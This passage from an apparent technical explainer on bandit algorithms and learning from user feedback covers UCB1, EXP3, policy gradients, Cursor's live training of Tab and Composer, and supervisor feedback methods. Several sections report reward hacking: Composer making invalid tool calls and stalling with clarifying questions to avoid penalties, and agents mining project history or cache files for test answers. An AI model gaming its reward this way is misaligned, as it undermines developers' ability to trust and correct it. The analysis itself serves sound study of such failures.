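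For success rates of 60% and 65%, the KL divergence is about 0.0054, and the main term is 9.3 ln T, compared with 160 ln T for UCB1. Much of this difference comes from how tight the proofs are, so UCB1 wouldn't necessarily lose 17 times as much in practice.

### EXP3

Assuming that each option has a fixed average reward is sometimes unrealistic. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) give the example of choosing a route for data through a network, where how well each route performs may follow no stable pattern. They allow any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, as long as it is fixed in advance. A rule without randomness, such as UCB1, can then earn nothing, because anyone who knows the rule can work out in advance which option it will choose in each round and set that option's reward to 0 and the others to 1.

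Their algorithm, EXP3, adapts Hedge to bandit feedback. Every option starts with a weight of 1, and each round has four steps:

1. Give option i the probability pᵢ = (1 − γ) × (its share of the total weight) + γ/K, where γ is a small number that sets the amount of exploration.
2. Draw an option at random with these probabilities and observe its reward x.
3. Estimate the reward of the chosen option as x/pᵢ, and that of every other option as 0.
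4. Multiply each option's weight by e^(γ × estimate / K).

The division in the third step corrects for the fact that EXP3 sees some options more often than others. Suppose two options both earn 0.5 every time, and EXP3 currently chooses the first with a probability of 90%. Over 100 decisions, the first collects about 45 and the second about 5, so without a correction the first would look nine times as good just because EXP3 chose it more often. After the division, the first option gets 0.56 about ninety times and the second gets 5 about ten times, and both add up to 50. In general, the estimate is x/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p × x/p = x. (Engineers use the same correction when they evaluate a new policy from an old policy's logs.)

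The corrected estimates are right on average but very noisy. In this example, the second option's estimate is 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the rest of the time. The γ/K term in the first step limits the noise by keeping every probability at or above γ/K. An estimate then can't exceed K/γ, so a single reward can't multiply a weight by more than e, about 2.7.

If T is known and γ is set accordingly, the regret of EXP3 compared with the best single option is at most 2.63√(TK ln K). This is roughly √K times the bound for Hedge, because EXP3 uses one result per decision instead of all K. The table applies all four bounds to the two fixes, with success rates of 60% and 65%, over 10,000 decisions. Using the worse fix every time would give a regret of 500.

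| Algorithm | Results it sees | Assumption about rewards | Regret bound | Bound for the two fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | All options | Limited range only | 2√(T ln K) | 167 |
| UCB1 | Chosen option | Fixed averages | 8 Σ (ln T)/Δᵢ plus a small constant | 1,474 |
| Thompson sampling | Chosen option | Fixed success rates | About ln T × Σ Δᵢ/d(μᵢ, μ*) plus a constant | 85 plus an unspecified constant |
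| EXP3 | Chosen option | Limited range, fixed in advance | 2.63√(TK ln K) | 310 |

EXP3's bound grows with the square root of T, while the bounds for UCB1 and Thompson sampling grow only with its logarithm. The logarithmic bounds keep the gaps between options fixed as T grows. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* shows that if the gap can depend on T, any algorithm can be forced into a regret of order √(KT) even when the options have fixed averages, so hostile rewards are not the reason for the square root. For 10,000 decisions, a difficult gap is about 0.01, because detecting a difference that small takes roughly 10,000 trials. By then the learner may have lost about 100, the square root of 10,000.

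For an ordinary product decision with success-or-failure results, Thompson sampling is usually the best algorithm to start with because it has a strong guarantee and needs no tuning. EXP3 makes more sense when someone may be choosing the rewards to defeat the algorithm.

### When feedback arrives late

All of these algorithms assume that the reward arrives before the next decision. The printer company doesn't learn whether a fix worked until it phones the customer a week later, after it has helped thousands of others. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that how much the delay hurts performance depends on whether each action's average reward is fixed.

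If they are, the extra regret that the delay causes for each option is at most the gap times the largest number of results the learner is waiting for at any one time. At 1,000 decisions a day and a delay of a week, up to 7,000 results are outstanding. With a gap of 0.05, the extra loss is at most 350 in total, however long the system runs. UCB1 needs almost no modification, since it can calculate its averages and bonuses from the rewards that have arrived.

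If the rewards can follow any pattern, the delay multiplies the bound instead. Joulani and colleagues' method runs several copies of an algorithm such as EXP3, and each copy waits for the result of its last decision before making another. With 7,000 results outstanding, this takes 7,001 copies, and each learns from only a tiny share of the data. The bound grows by a factor of √7,001, or about 84. For two options and a million decisions, the bound on average regret rises from 0.003 to 0.26, which makes the guarantee almost useless. Joulani and colleagues did not prove that every bandit algorithm must do this badly, and research on the problem has continued. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) cites work on "best-of-both-worlds" bandit algorithms, which aim to do well under either assumption.

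Delay also affects UCB1 and Thompson sampling differently. Suppose the company has to make 1,000 more decisions before it gets any new results on the two fixes. UCB1 gives all 1,000 customers fix A, because A's total stays higher until new results arrive. Thompson sampling gives fix A to about 360 customers and fix B to the other 640. Agrawal and Goyal report that, in other researchers' experiments, Thompson sampling worked better when results were delayed, and suggest that its randomness makes it less likely to get stuck with an early bad decision.

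### When the best option changes

A printer fix may stop working after a software update, and readers lose interest in yesterday's news. An algorithm that averages over its whole history reacts slowly to such changes. Suppose fix B worked for 65% of 5,000 customers and now works for only 30%. Its overall average would fall to 60%, the success rate of fix A, only after about 833 more customers had tried it. If the company averaged only the last 500 results, this would take about 71 customers.

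Comparing the learner with one fixed option no longer makes much sense here, because the best choice may be A in March and B in April. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) compare the learner with someone who always knows which option is currently best. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) uses the same standard for both sudden and gradual changes. Garivier and Moulines study two modifications of UCB1. Sliding-window UCB uses only the results of the last τ decisions. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every old result by a number γ slightly below 1 after each decision, so old evidence fades gradually. If γ is 0.9975, the total weight of all past decisions never exceeds 400.

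If the averages change suddenly V times in T decisions, and the designers choose the window or discount to suit V and T, the regret is of order √(VT ln T) for the sliding window and √(VT) × ln T for discounting. That is far more than UCB1's ln T when nothing changes, but Garivier and Moulines prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √T once changes are possible. An algorithm whose regret is of order ln T in stable conditions rarely tests the options that look worse, so it can take a long time to detect that one of them has improved. Its regret can then reach order T/ln T, which is nearly proportional to T.

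One of their simulations shows that UCB1 sometimes reacts quickly. The three options had success rates of 50%, 30% and 40%, except that the third option's rate was 90% between decisions 3,000 and 5,000. UCB1 detected the rise quickly because it had tried the third option so seldom that the option's bonus was still large. After the rate fell back, UCB1 took a very long time to return to the first option. Both modified versions adapted much faster.

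Designers have to guess how fast conditions will change, and the right memory can be short. In simulations with 10 to 20 changes in 500 to 2,500 decisions, *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) set the discount for UCB between 0.95 and 0.98, which limits the total weight of the past to 20 to about 60 decisions. For a discounted form of Thompson sampling, it used 0.40 to 0.75, or two to four decisions. Such a short memory would be wasteful in a stable system, because the learner would keep repeating tests whose results it had forgotten. If changes keep coming at a steady rate, the bounds for both modified versions of UCB grow in proportion to T, so they no longer guarantee that the average regret will fall to zero.

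### When actions change later situations

In a bandit problem, an action affects its own reward but not later situations. The fix that one customer gets for a printer does not affect the next customer's printer, so the printer company can treat each decision separately. The same is roughly true of many choices of headlines and advertisements.

A decision can still be a single step when its reward depends on the situation or arrives late. Slivkins describes contextual bandits, which can use facts about the user or the task, as a case where the observed context fully explains how the average rewards change. A loan may take years to repay, but approving it is still a single step if the approval doesn't affect who applies next.

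The problem is different when the same person comes back, because one action can affect how they respond to the next. Suppose a health app sends reminders to take a walk, and a user walks on 20% of days without one. A reminder raises this to 50% if the user got none the day before, but only to 25% if they did, because they tire of reminders. A contextual bandit that knows about yesterday's reminder will still send one every day, since 50% and 25% are both higher than 20%. From the second day on, the user walks on 25% of days. If the app sent a reminder every other day, the user would walk on 35% of days, the average of 50% and 20%.

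Ordinary regret doesn't reveal this mistake. Each day, the app chose the action with the higher immediate reward in that day's situation, so its regret is zero. The bound for Hedge has the same limitation. It holds even if the losses depend on the algorithm's choices, but it compares Hedge with the best option under the losses that occurred, and choosing a different option might have led to different losses.

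Full reinforcement learning deals with this by adding the value of the next situation to the immediate reward. If the system sent a reminder yesterday, sending another today gives a 25% chance of a walk, and a reminder tomorrow would also have a 25% chance of working because the user would still be tired of them. Sending nothing today gives a 20% chance of a walk but raises the chance that a reminder works tomorrow to 50%. Over the two days, waiting gives 0.7 expected walks, compared with 0.5 for sending reminders on both days.

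The learner now has to find out how each action changes the situation as well as what reward it brings. There are 16,384 different ways to send or not send a reminder over 14 days, and any of the earlier choices might have contributed to a walk on the last day. A summary of the situation, such as "reminder yesterday", makes this manageable, but only if it includes everything that affects later situations and rewards. Designers who are unsure whether they have this kind of problem can randomise today's action and check whether it changes later situations or rewards. If it doesn't, the simpler bandit method will learn faster.

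A system can also combine full reinforcement learning with a bandit algorithm. *Agent57* (2020) describes a program that learned to play Atari games through full reinforcement learning. It used a bandit algorithm, a simplified sliding-window UCB, to choose which policy to play with next, because the most useful policy changed during training.

### What low regret leaves out

Regret measures how well a system does on the reward it was given. If Meta had used a bandit algorithm to choose among its three chatbots by their heart reactions, the algorithm would have settled on the one that said goodbye too often and was the least helpful, and its regret would have been low. Regret bounds also count false rewards from a malicious user as real. And regret compares the learner only with the options it has, so a learner choosing between two bad printer fixes can have very low regret and still leave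 most customers with a broken printer.

When rewards are limited to a fixed range, a useless suggestion and a dangerous one can both score 0, and the algorithm then won't learn to avoid the dangerous one more than the useless one. Designers can give the dangerous one a much lower score, but the bounds grow in proportion to the range. If the worst outcome counts as 100 times as bad as an ordinary failure, the guarantee for EXP3 becomes about 100 times weaker. Removing dangerous options before the algorithm starts is usually safer than letting it learn that they are dangerous by trying them.

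Exploration can also harm the people it is tried on, such as patients in a medical trial. Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients, another cures 65%, and the trial has 10,000 patients. Splitting them equally gives 5,000 people the worse treatment and cures about 250 fewer than if everyone had received the better one. Lai and Robbins's limit suggests that even the best algorithm would give the worse treatment to about 1,700 people and cure about 85 fewer, although the formula is exact only in the long run. Those 85 people go uncured for knowledge that mostly benefits later patients. Regret adds up everyone's losses, so it would be the same if all 85 came from one hospital or one ethnic group.

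People who can choose for themselves may refuse to try less certain options, since each would prefer the one that looks best now. Slivkins devotes a chapter to this problem and describes a technique called "hidden exploration", which mixes a few experimental recommendations with many ordinary ones without telling people which kind they are getting. Following the recommendation is then still in each person's interest on average. Withholding this information may be acceptable for restaurant recommendations, but a doctor testing a treatment has to ask the patient first.

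## Updating a large model from its users' behaviour

The printer company could keep a separate record for each of its two fixes. A language model that completes code can write so many different suggestions that most appear only once, so separate records would be useless. Its developers instead have to change the model's weights so that suggestions that earned a high reward become more likely, along with similar suggestions in similar code. Policy gradient methods do this. Cursor, the company behind the code editor in the first example, uses them on a model that serves live users.

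### Where the policy gradient comes from

Take a single situation. If π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, and R(a) is the average reward for that action, then the policy's average reward is

J = Σ π(a) R(a).

The developers want to know how J changes when they adjust the model's weights, θ. The rewards come from users and don't depend on θ, so only the probabilities change, and the slope is

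∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a).

This sum covers every suggestion the model could have written, but the company sees a reaction only to the one it showed. A rule from calculus solves the problem. The slope of log π(a) is the slope of π(a) divided by π(a), so ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a), and therefore

∇J = Σ π(a) × ∇log π(a) × R(a).

Each term is now weighted by π(a), how often the policy picks action a. The company can therefore estimate the sum by letting the policy act, multiplying each reward by the slope of log π(a), and averaging the results.

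We can check this with the writing assistant from the first example. It shows a suggestion half of the time, and writers accept 40% of what it shows. In 100 decisions, writers accept about 20 suggestions and reject about 30. Each acceptance contributes 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and each rejection contributes −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125. The other 50 decisions contribute nothing. The total is 3.75, or 0.0375 per decision, which is the average change in θ given earlier.

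The estimate works only if actions appear in the data as often as the current policy would pick them. Suppose the model can offer either a single line, which earns 0.3 on average, or a whole block, which earns 0.2. Last week it offered each half of the time, and now it offers the line 90% of the time. With one adjustable number, the slope of the logarithm is 0.1 for the line and −0.9 for the block. Fresh data give

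0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.009,

so the model moves slightly further towards the line, as it should. Last week's log gives

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.075.

This update is about eight times as large and goes in the wrong direction. The block earns a positive reward too, and the old log contains five times as many blocks as the current policy would produce.

Developers can correct for this by weighting each old example by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, much as EXP3 divides by the probability of its choice. Here the ratios are 1.8 for the line and 0.2 for the block, which brings the answer back to 0.009. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the ratio for a whole suggestion is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the new model gives each of 50 tokens a probability only 10%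 higher than the old model did, that product is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A few such examples would dominate the update, so it's usually better to collect new data.

### Cursor Tab

Tab, Cursor's completion model, runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. According to Jain, Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint and collect the data for the next update, so each update can draw on roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

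Under the simplified reward from the first example, showing a suggestion is worthwhile only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor could set any other threshold c by giving 1 − c for acceptance and −c for rejection, with showing nothing still earning 0. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the suggestion's length and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

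An alternative is to leave the completion model unchanged and train a second model to block weak suggestions. Jain cites an outside analysis from 2022 which found that GitHub Copilot did this with a small model that used 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the small model's score was below 15%. Cursor preferred to change Tab itself, because Tab already contains a detailed representation of the code. Training with a policy gradient can also make the model write better suggestions, which a filter can't do.

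The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and users would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to 487. The benefit was mostly fewer interruptions, which a reward that penalises rejected suggestions should produce. However, the figures compare two whole models, so they don't show how much of the change came from live training.

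RLinf tried to reproduce the method with open-source software. GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, compares several answers to the same request. A user of code completion sees only one, so RLinf used a simplified form of PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far one update can move the model. RLinf had too few users for a live test, so an AI judge rated the completions from 0 to 10. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family without this training. The experiment shows that the algorithm can work with one answer per request, but it doesn't show that programmers would have preferred the results.

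### Composer's five-hour cycle

Tab's task is short, and the user reacts almost at once. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, works over many steps, reading files, running commands and editing a project. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, which reproduce the computer fairly well but not the person giving the instructions. Jackson and colleagues began training on real sessions to avoid that weakness.

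Each five-hour cycle starts in the user's editor, where software records what people do with Composer's work. The rewards come from billions of tokens of sessions with the current checkpoint, and the update changes all the model's weights. The new version may be worse in some unexpected way, so Cursor releases it only if tests, including its own CursorBench, show no significant decline. Users usually react within an hour of an edit, which helps keep the cycle short.

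Cursor accepts somewhat staler data in its simulated training. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that simulated sessions and weight updates run in parallel, so the weights may change before a session ends. This loses perhaps a few per cent through imperfect updates but keeps half of the hardware from sitting idle. Live training has less room for stale data, which Jackson and colleagues warn would make the model more likely to push some behaviour past the point where it helps.

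Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5. The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are relative changes, and Cursor did not publish the baselines. If 80% of edits had survived before, about 82% would survive afterwards. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting that difference would take about 7,500 edits per version, which is easy at Cursor's scale.

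It is less certain what the measures mean. If the first figure is a share of the edits made, a model could raise it by attempting only safe edits. The gains are also small relative to the amount of earlier training. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), reinforcement learning and other late training had already used more computing power than the base model's original training.

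### Two ways Composer cheated

Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded every training example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples brought no negative reward.

The update rule is enough to explain these calls, though Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer would succeed at a certain task 20% of the time. The average reward for trying is then −0.6, while discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. Each failure makes trying less likely and everything else more likely, including a broken call that was never rewarded. Tab's reward of 0 for silence works the same way, but its designers wanted it to hold back when it would probably be wrong, whereas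 someone who gives Composer a task wants it to try. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also received −1 in this example, trying would again be the better choice.

The other fault was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. This is harder to fix than the broken calls because Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited anything. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the engineers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the share.

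### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking, since the model can exploit a flaw anywhere between the user's editor and the reward. But they argue that hacks are harder to sustain than in a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack alerts developers to a flaw they can fix.

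The two faults only partly support this. Users were present both times, and both hacks still took hold. People who got broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had thrown those examples away, so their annoyance could not affect the training. The engineers found the excess of questions by watching how often Composer edited code. Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward leads to a better model "by definition" if the reward captures what users want. That is true, but in both cases the reward did not capture what users wanted.

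Developers can monitor simulated training too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one task the model found a leftover cache file and worked out the missing function's signature from it. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party library. Cursor discovered both behaviours with AI monitoring tools, without relying on users.

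The argument for training on real sessions is stronger for cheating that depends on the task being artificial. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, reports that agents searched a project's history, or copies of it online, for the solution to a test. Cursor now removes the history and restricts internet access during these tests, although real programmers use both. A user's own project usually has no hidden answer, and searching its history is ordinary work. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks that earn rewards there. Training on real sessions reduces the difference between training and actual use that such tricks exploit.

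Real users don't protect against a hack that they like or fail to notice. People rewarded Meta's chatbot for its affectionate goodbyes, and a programmer may keep code that looks right but fails a month later, long after Composer has received its reward. A hack in live training also affects customers until someone finds it, rather than only wasting computing time as it would in a simulation. Cursor's argument therefore holds for hacks that quickly annoy people, provided the annoyance affects the reward or a measure that the engineers watch.

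Robinson's talk describes a slower way to use feedback, in which Cursor groups users' ratings and comments by weakness, then designs harder tests and training tasks to address those weaknesses. Automated checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, can supply the rewards. A misunderstood complaint may lead to a badly chosen training task, but it doesn't directly reward the wrong behaviour.

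Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data that record how developers work with agents. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) emphasises the later model's larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks. With so many changes at once, it isn't possible to tell from improvements in the finished models how much live feedback contributes.

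### Learning from a reply without a score

A numerical reward shows how well an answer did but not which part of it to change. If a user dislikes a 300-token answer and the system records −1, a basic policy gradient pushes down the probability of all 300 tokens, including the good ones. These errors average out only with a lot of data. Users who reply in writing often identify the fault directly.

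Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the model's own understanding of the reply to decide which tokens to change. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user points out that this isn't what they asked for. The system then shows the model the original question together with the user's complaint and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its old answer. The score for token i is

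Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens),

where x is the conversation up to the answer, yᵢ is the token, and o is the user's reply. This score takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient.

Suppose the model gave "YES" a probability of 50% and the comma after it 60%, and the complaint changes these to 55% and 6%. The scores are about +0.1 for "YES" and −2.3 for the comma. The update hardly affects the answer but makes the model much less likely to continue after it. If the user had instead changed the subject, the two sets of probabilities would be similar and the model would learn little. In one test, a user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", and the scores for the email were close to zero.

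Kleine Buening and colleagues call this self-distillation because the model that has seen the reply acts as a teacher for the same model without the reply. Minimising the KL divergence between the two gives the same update on average. The method needs no reward model, and it recalculates the probabilities of an existing answer instead of generating a new one. However, it can't train the model to use a correction that the model can't interpret.

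Their main experiment used logged conversations, with no live users. They took about 50,000 replies from 14,000 conversations with ChatGPT models, in a collection chosen for signs of feedback. As a check, they repeated the training with 14,000 conversations drawn at random. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
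|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but the data were far from ideal. Other models had written the logged answers, so the data were off-policy, and the researchers could not reweight them because they didn't know how probable each answer was under the model that wrote it. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on mathematics and coding. Training it to imitate the logged answers instead lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. Many of those answers came from older models, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

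Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested the method on-policy with simulated users, one of whom preferred short, casual answers suitable for beginners. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. But another language model played both the user and the judge, and it probably expressed the user's preferences more consistently than a person would. They also warn that the method doesn't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

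Cursor used a similar technique for Composer 2.5, but with short written hints in place of users' replies. If Composer called a tool that didn't exist, for example, the system inserted a list of the available tools just before the mistake and recalculated the model's probabilities. It then trained the model towards those probabilities without the hint, for that step only. This corrects mistakes much more precisely than the final reward for a session, since a single bad call among hundreds has little effect on that reward. However, Cursor has to know what a good hint would be.

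### Turning experience into lessons

A user's reply to one answer may contain nothing useful for the next task. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper, proposes drawing general lessons from many attempts before changing the weights. It also addresses the problem that a developer usually can't rerun a task on the user's computer.

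The model first works in the user's environment, and the system saves a text record of what it did and what happened. The same model then reads these records one at a time and adds a few lessons to a growing list, such as a rule it has inferred. For training, a frozen copy of the model receives the lessons in its prompt and acts as the teacher. The copy being trained doesn't see the lessons. It writes its own next response from points in the saved records, and the update moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. These responses are on-policy because the copy being trained writes them, and the developer doesn't need the user's computer to produce them. The developer can then release the new model, collect better attempts and repeat the process.

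The experiments involved no human users. The models played two simple text games without being told the rules. In Frozen Lake they had to cross a nine-square grid without falling into either of two holes, and in Sokoban they had to push a box to a target. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 7.3% of Frozen Lake games at the start, 23.8% with its own lessons in the prompt, and 31.1% after training had moved those lessons into its weights. Lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B helped less, raising the smaller model's success rate to only 22.7% after training. Microsoft's researchers suggest that the larger model's strategies were too difficult for the smaller one.

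Training on lessons summarised from experience worked much better than training on the raw records. On Sokoban, a model's success rate rose from 7.5% to 21.4% with the lessons, but only to 7.8% with the raw records. On-policy training also preserved the model's ability to follow unrelated instructions, which declined when the researchers trained it on the teacher's responses.

These games are much easier to learn from than people. The game's feedback on whether the player fell into a hole is always correct, while a user may complain about a correct answer or give a reason that applies only to one project. The method has no independent check on whether a lesson is true. A mistaken lesson could influence training on every task where the teacher is given it, whereas self-distillation from a single mistaken reply affects one answer.

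### Learning from what users leave in place

Users can also show a model the right answer by writing it themselves. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train a code completion model for live users at Tencent Cloud. When the editor requests a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks the text between them until the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. The text there at that point is the user's final version, whether the user accepted, edited or ignored the suggestion.

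That final version often includes much more than the next step, so another language model shortens it to what would have been a useful suggestion at the time. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal information. Some examples have an empty answer, to teach the model when to show nothing. With 50,000 examples, about one empty example for every ten others worked best, because too many made the model suggest code too rarely. The developers then fine-tuned the model on the shortened code using ordinary supervised learning.

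Unlike Tab's method, Echo can learn from situations where the assistant made no suggestion, because the programmer still writes something. It avoids much of the problem of bandit feedback. But it trains the model to imitate text that the model didn't write, and such training caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning in the experiments described earlier.

The service had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who averaged 273 requests each a day. Over five months of improvements to the system, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the improvement extended beyond fitting the habits of Tencent's own programmers. In a separate offline test on Python, more training data generally improved results, with no clear limit up to 200,000 examples.

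The amount of useful code increased much less than the acceptance rate. Inside Tencent Cloud, the assistant's share of users' code rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. If the number and length of suggestions and the total amount of code had stayed the same, 39% more acceptances would have raised that share to about 49%. The newer model therefore probably made fewer or shorter suggestions, as the new Tab did. The company's internal monthly figures also compare different periods, so changes in the users or their work may account for part of the rise.

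The final code isn't always a good training target. Programmers leave temporary fixes in place, which the Echo team calls an unsolved problem. They also accept suggestions that are merely good enough, and the next round of training then uses these as targets, even though the programmer might have written something better without them. The model's developers could check for this by hiding suggestions in a small random share of cases and comparing the code people write there with the code they keep elsewhere.

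## Learning from a supervisor's ratings and corrections

A supervisor is there to teach the system, unlike the programmers who use Echo, so the designers can choose what kind of feedback to ask for. Most methods for learning from a supervisor come from robotics and video games, where mistakes are easy to see and a person can take the controls.

### What a supervisor can supply

Suppose a supervisor sees a delivery robot drifting towards the right-hand wall of a hospital corridor. They could respond in several ways.

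| Feedback | Example | What the learner finds out | What the supervisor has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or disapproval | "Bad" | Whether the action was good, but not what to do instead | Watch and press a button |
| Comparison | "The second run was better" | Which attempt is better, but not whether either is good | Watch two attempts |
| Relative feedback | "More to the left" | The direction of the improvement, but not its size | Know which way the action was wrong |
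| Advice | "Slow down near doors" | What to do whenever the condition holds | Find a rule and put it in a form the system can use |
| Correction | Steering back to the middle | A better action from the place where the robot went wrong | Work out a better action and often carry it out |
| Demonstration | Driving the whole corridor | A good action in every situation along the way | Do the whole task well |

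Some kinds of feedback give the robot much more information than others. Suppose its steering has 63 positions and only one is right. If the supervisor says only "right" or "wrong", the robot may have to try nearly all of them. If the supervisor says "more to the left" or "more to the right", the robot can start in the middle and discard at least half of the remaining positions each time, so it needs at most six tries. If the supervisor demonstrates the right position, the robot doesn't have to search for it.

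Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, found a similar pattern in simulations. They trained a neural network to predict a trainer's relative feedback, then used its predictions to adjust the learner's actions while it explored. In a billiards game, this method needed a fifth as many labels as good-or-bad ratings to speed up learning by the same amount, and it worked at least as well as using the same number of demonstrations. In a navigation task, 350 to 500 labels were enough, about a tenth as many as ratings required, but 50 to 100 demonstrations also worked.

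A program with access to good actions supplied the labels for these comparisons. For a final test, the researchers themselves labelled 500 actions as "already optimal", "clockwise" or "counterclockwise". This took less than 40 minutes, or about five seconds per label. The resulting policy steered a real four-legged robot through obstacle courses.

The method is better at small adjustments than large ones. When Schiavi and colleagues rotated the simulated robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 labels raised it to 82%. In a very different building, where the robot succeeded 68% of the time, feedback made it slightly worse. Perfect corrections of up to 180 degrees would have raised its success rate to 93%, but the network couldn't learn such large changes from the labels.

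Feedback that carries less information can still be the right choice, because judging a task is often easier than doing it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give the example of flying a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert. They add that a trainer may know that a robot did badly without knowing why, which makes advice harder to give than disapproval. *Deep TAMER* (2017) reports that nine people each spent 15 minutes training a program to play a bowling video game, and six of the programs ended up playing better than their trainers.

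Designers could also combine several types of feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six types in ten simulated environments: ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations, descriptions (a score for a whole group of similar situations and actions) and comparisons between descriptions. For each type, they trained a reward model and then used it to train a policy.

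Other types of feedback often matched or beat comparisons, the most widely used type. Descriptions generally did best and were the least sensitive to errors in the feedback. But a program generated all the feedback, and each description gave the average true reward for its group, which a person would struggle to estimate. Averaging the reward models for all six types did as well as the best single type in one simulated running task, but no better than the average single type in a walking task. A reward model's agreement with the true reward poorly predicted how well the resulting policy performed, so designers have to test the policy itself.

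### TAMER

A reinforcement learning algorithm can go wrong if it treats a supervisor's approval as a reward and maximises the total over time. For example, if a supervisor praises a robot for every step towards a door and says nothing when it backs away, the robot can collect unlimited praise by going back and forth. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research that found such "positive reward cycles".

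Knox and Stone's method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), treats each signal as a judgment of what the system has just done. It learns a model that predicts the signal the trainer would give for each action in each situation, then chooses the action with the highest prediction. After each signal, TAMER adjusts the model to reduce the error in its prediction. The system can keep using the model to choose actions after the trainer has left.

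TAMER doesn't add up future signals, because Knox and Stone expect the trainer to have already considered the consequences. In the health app example, a trainer who knew that people tire of reminders would disapprove of a second one in a row. TAMER could then learn to skip it without learning how reminders affect the next day. But if the trainer overlooks a consequence, TAMER has no other way to learn about it.

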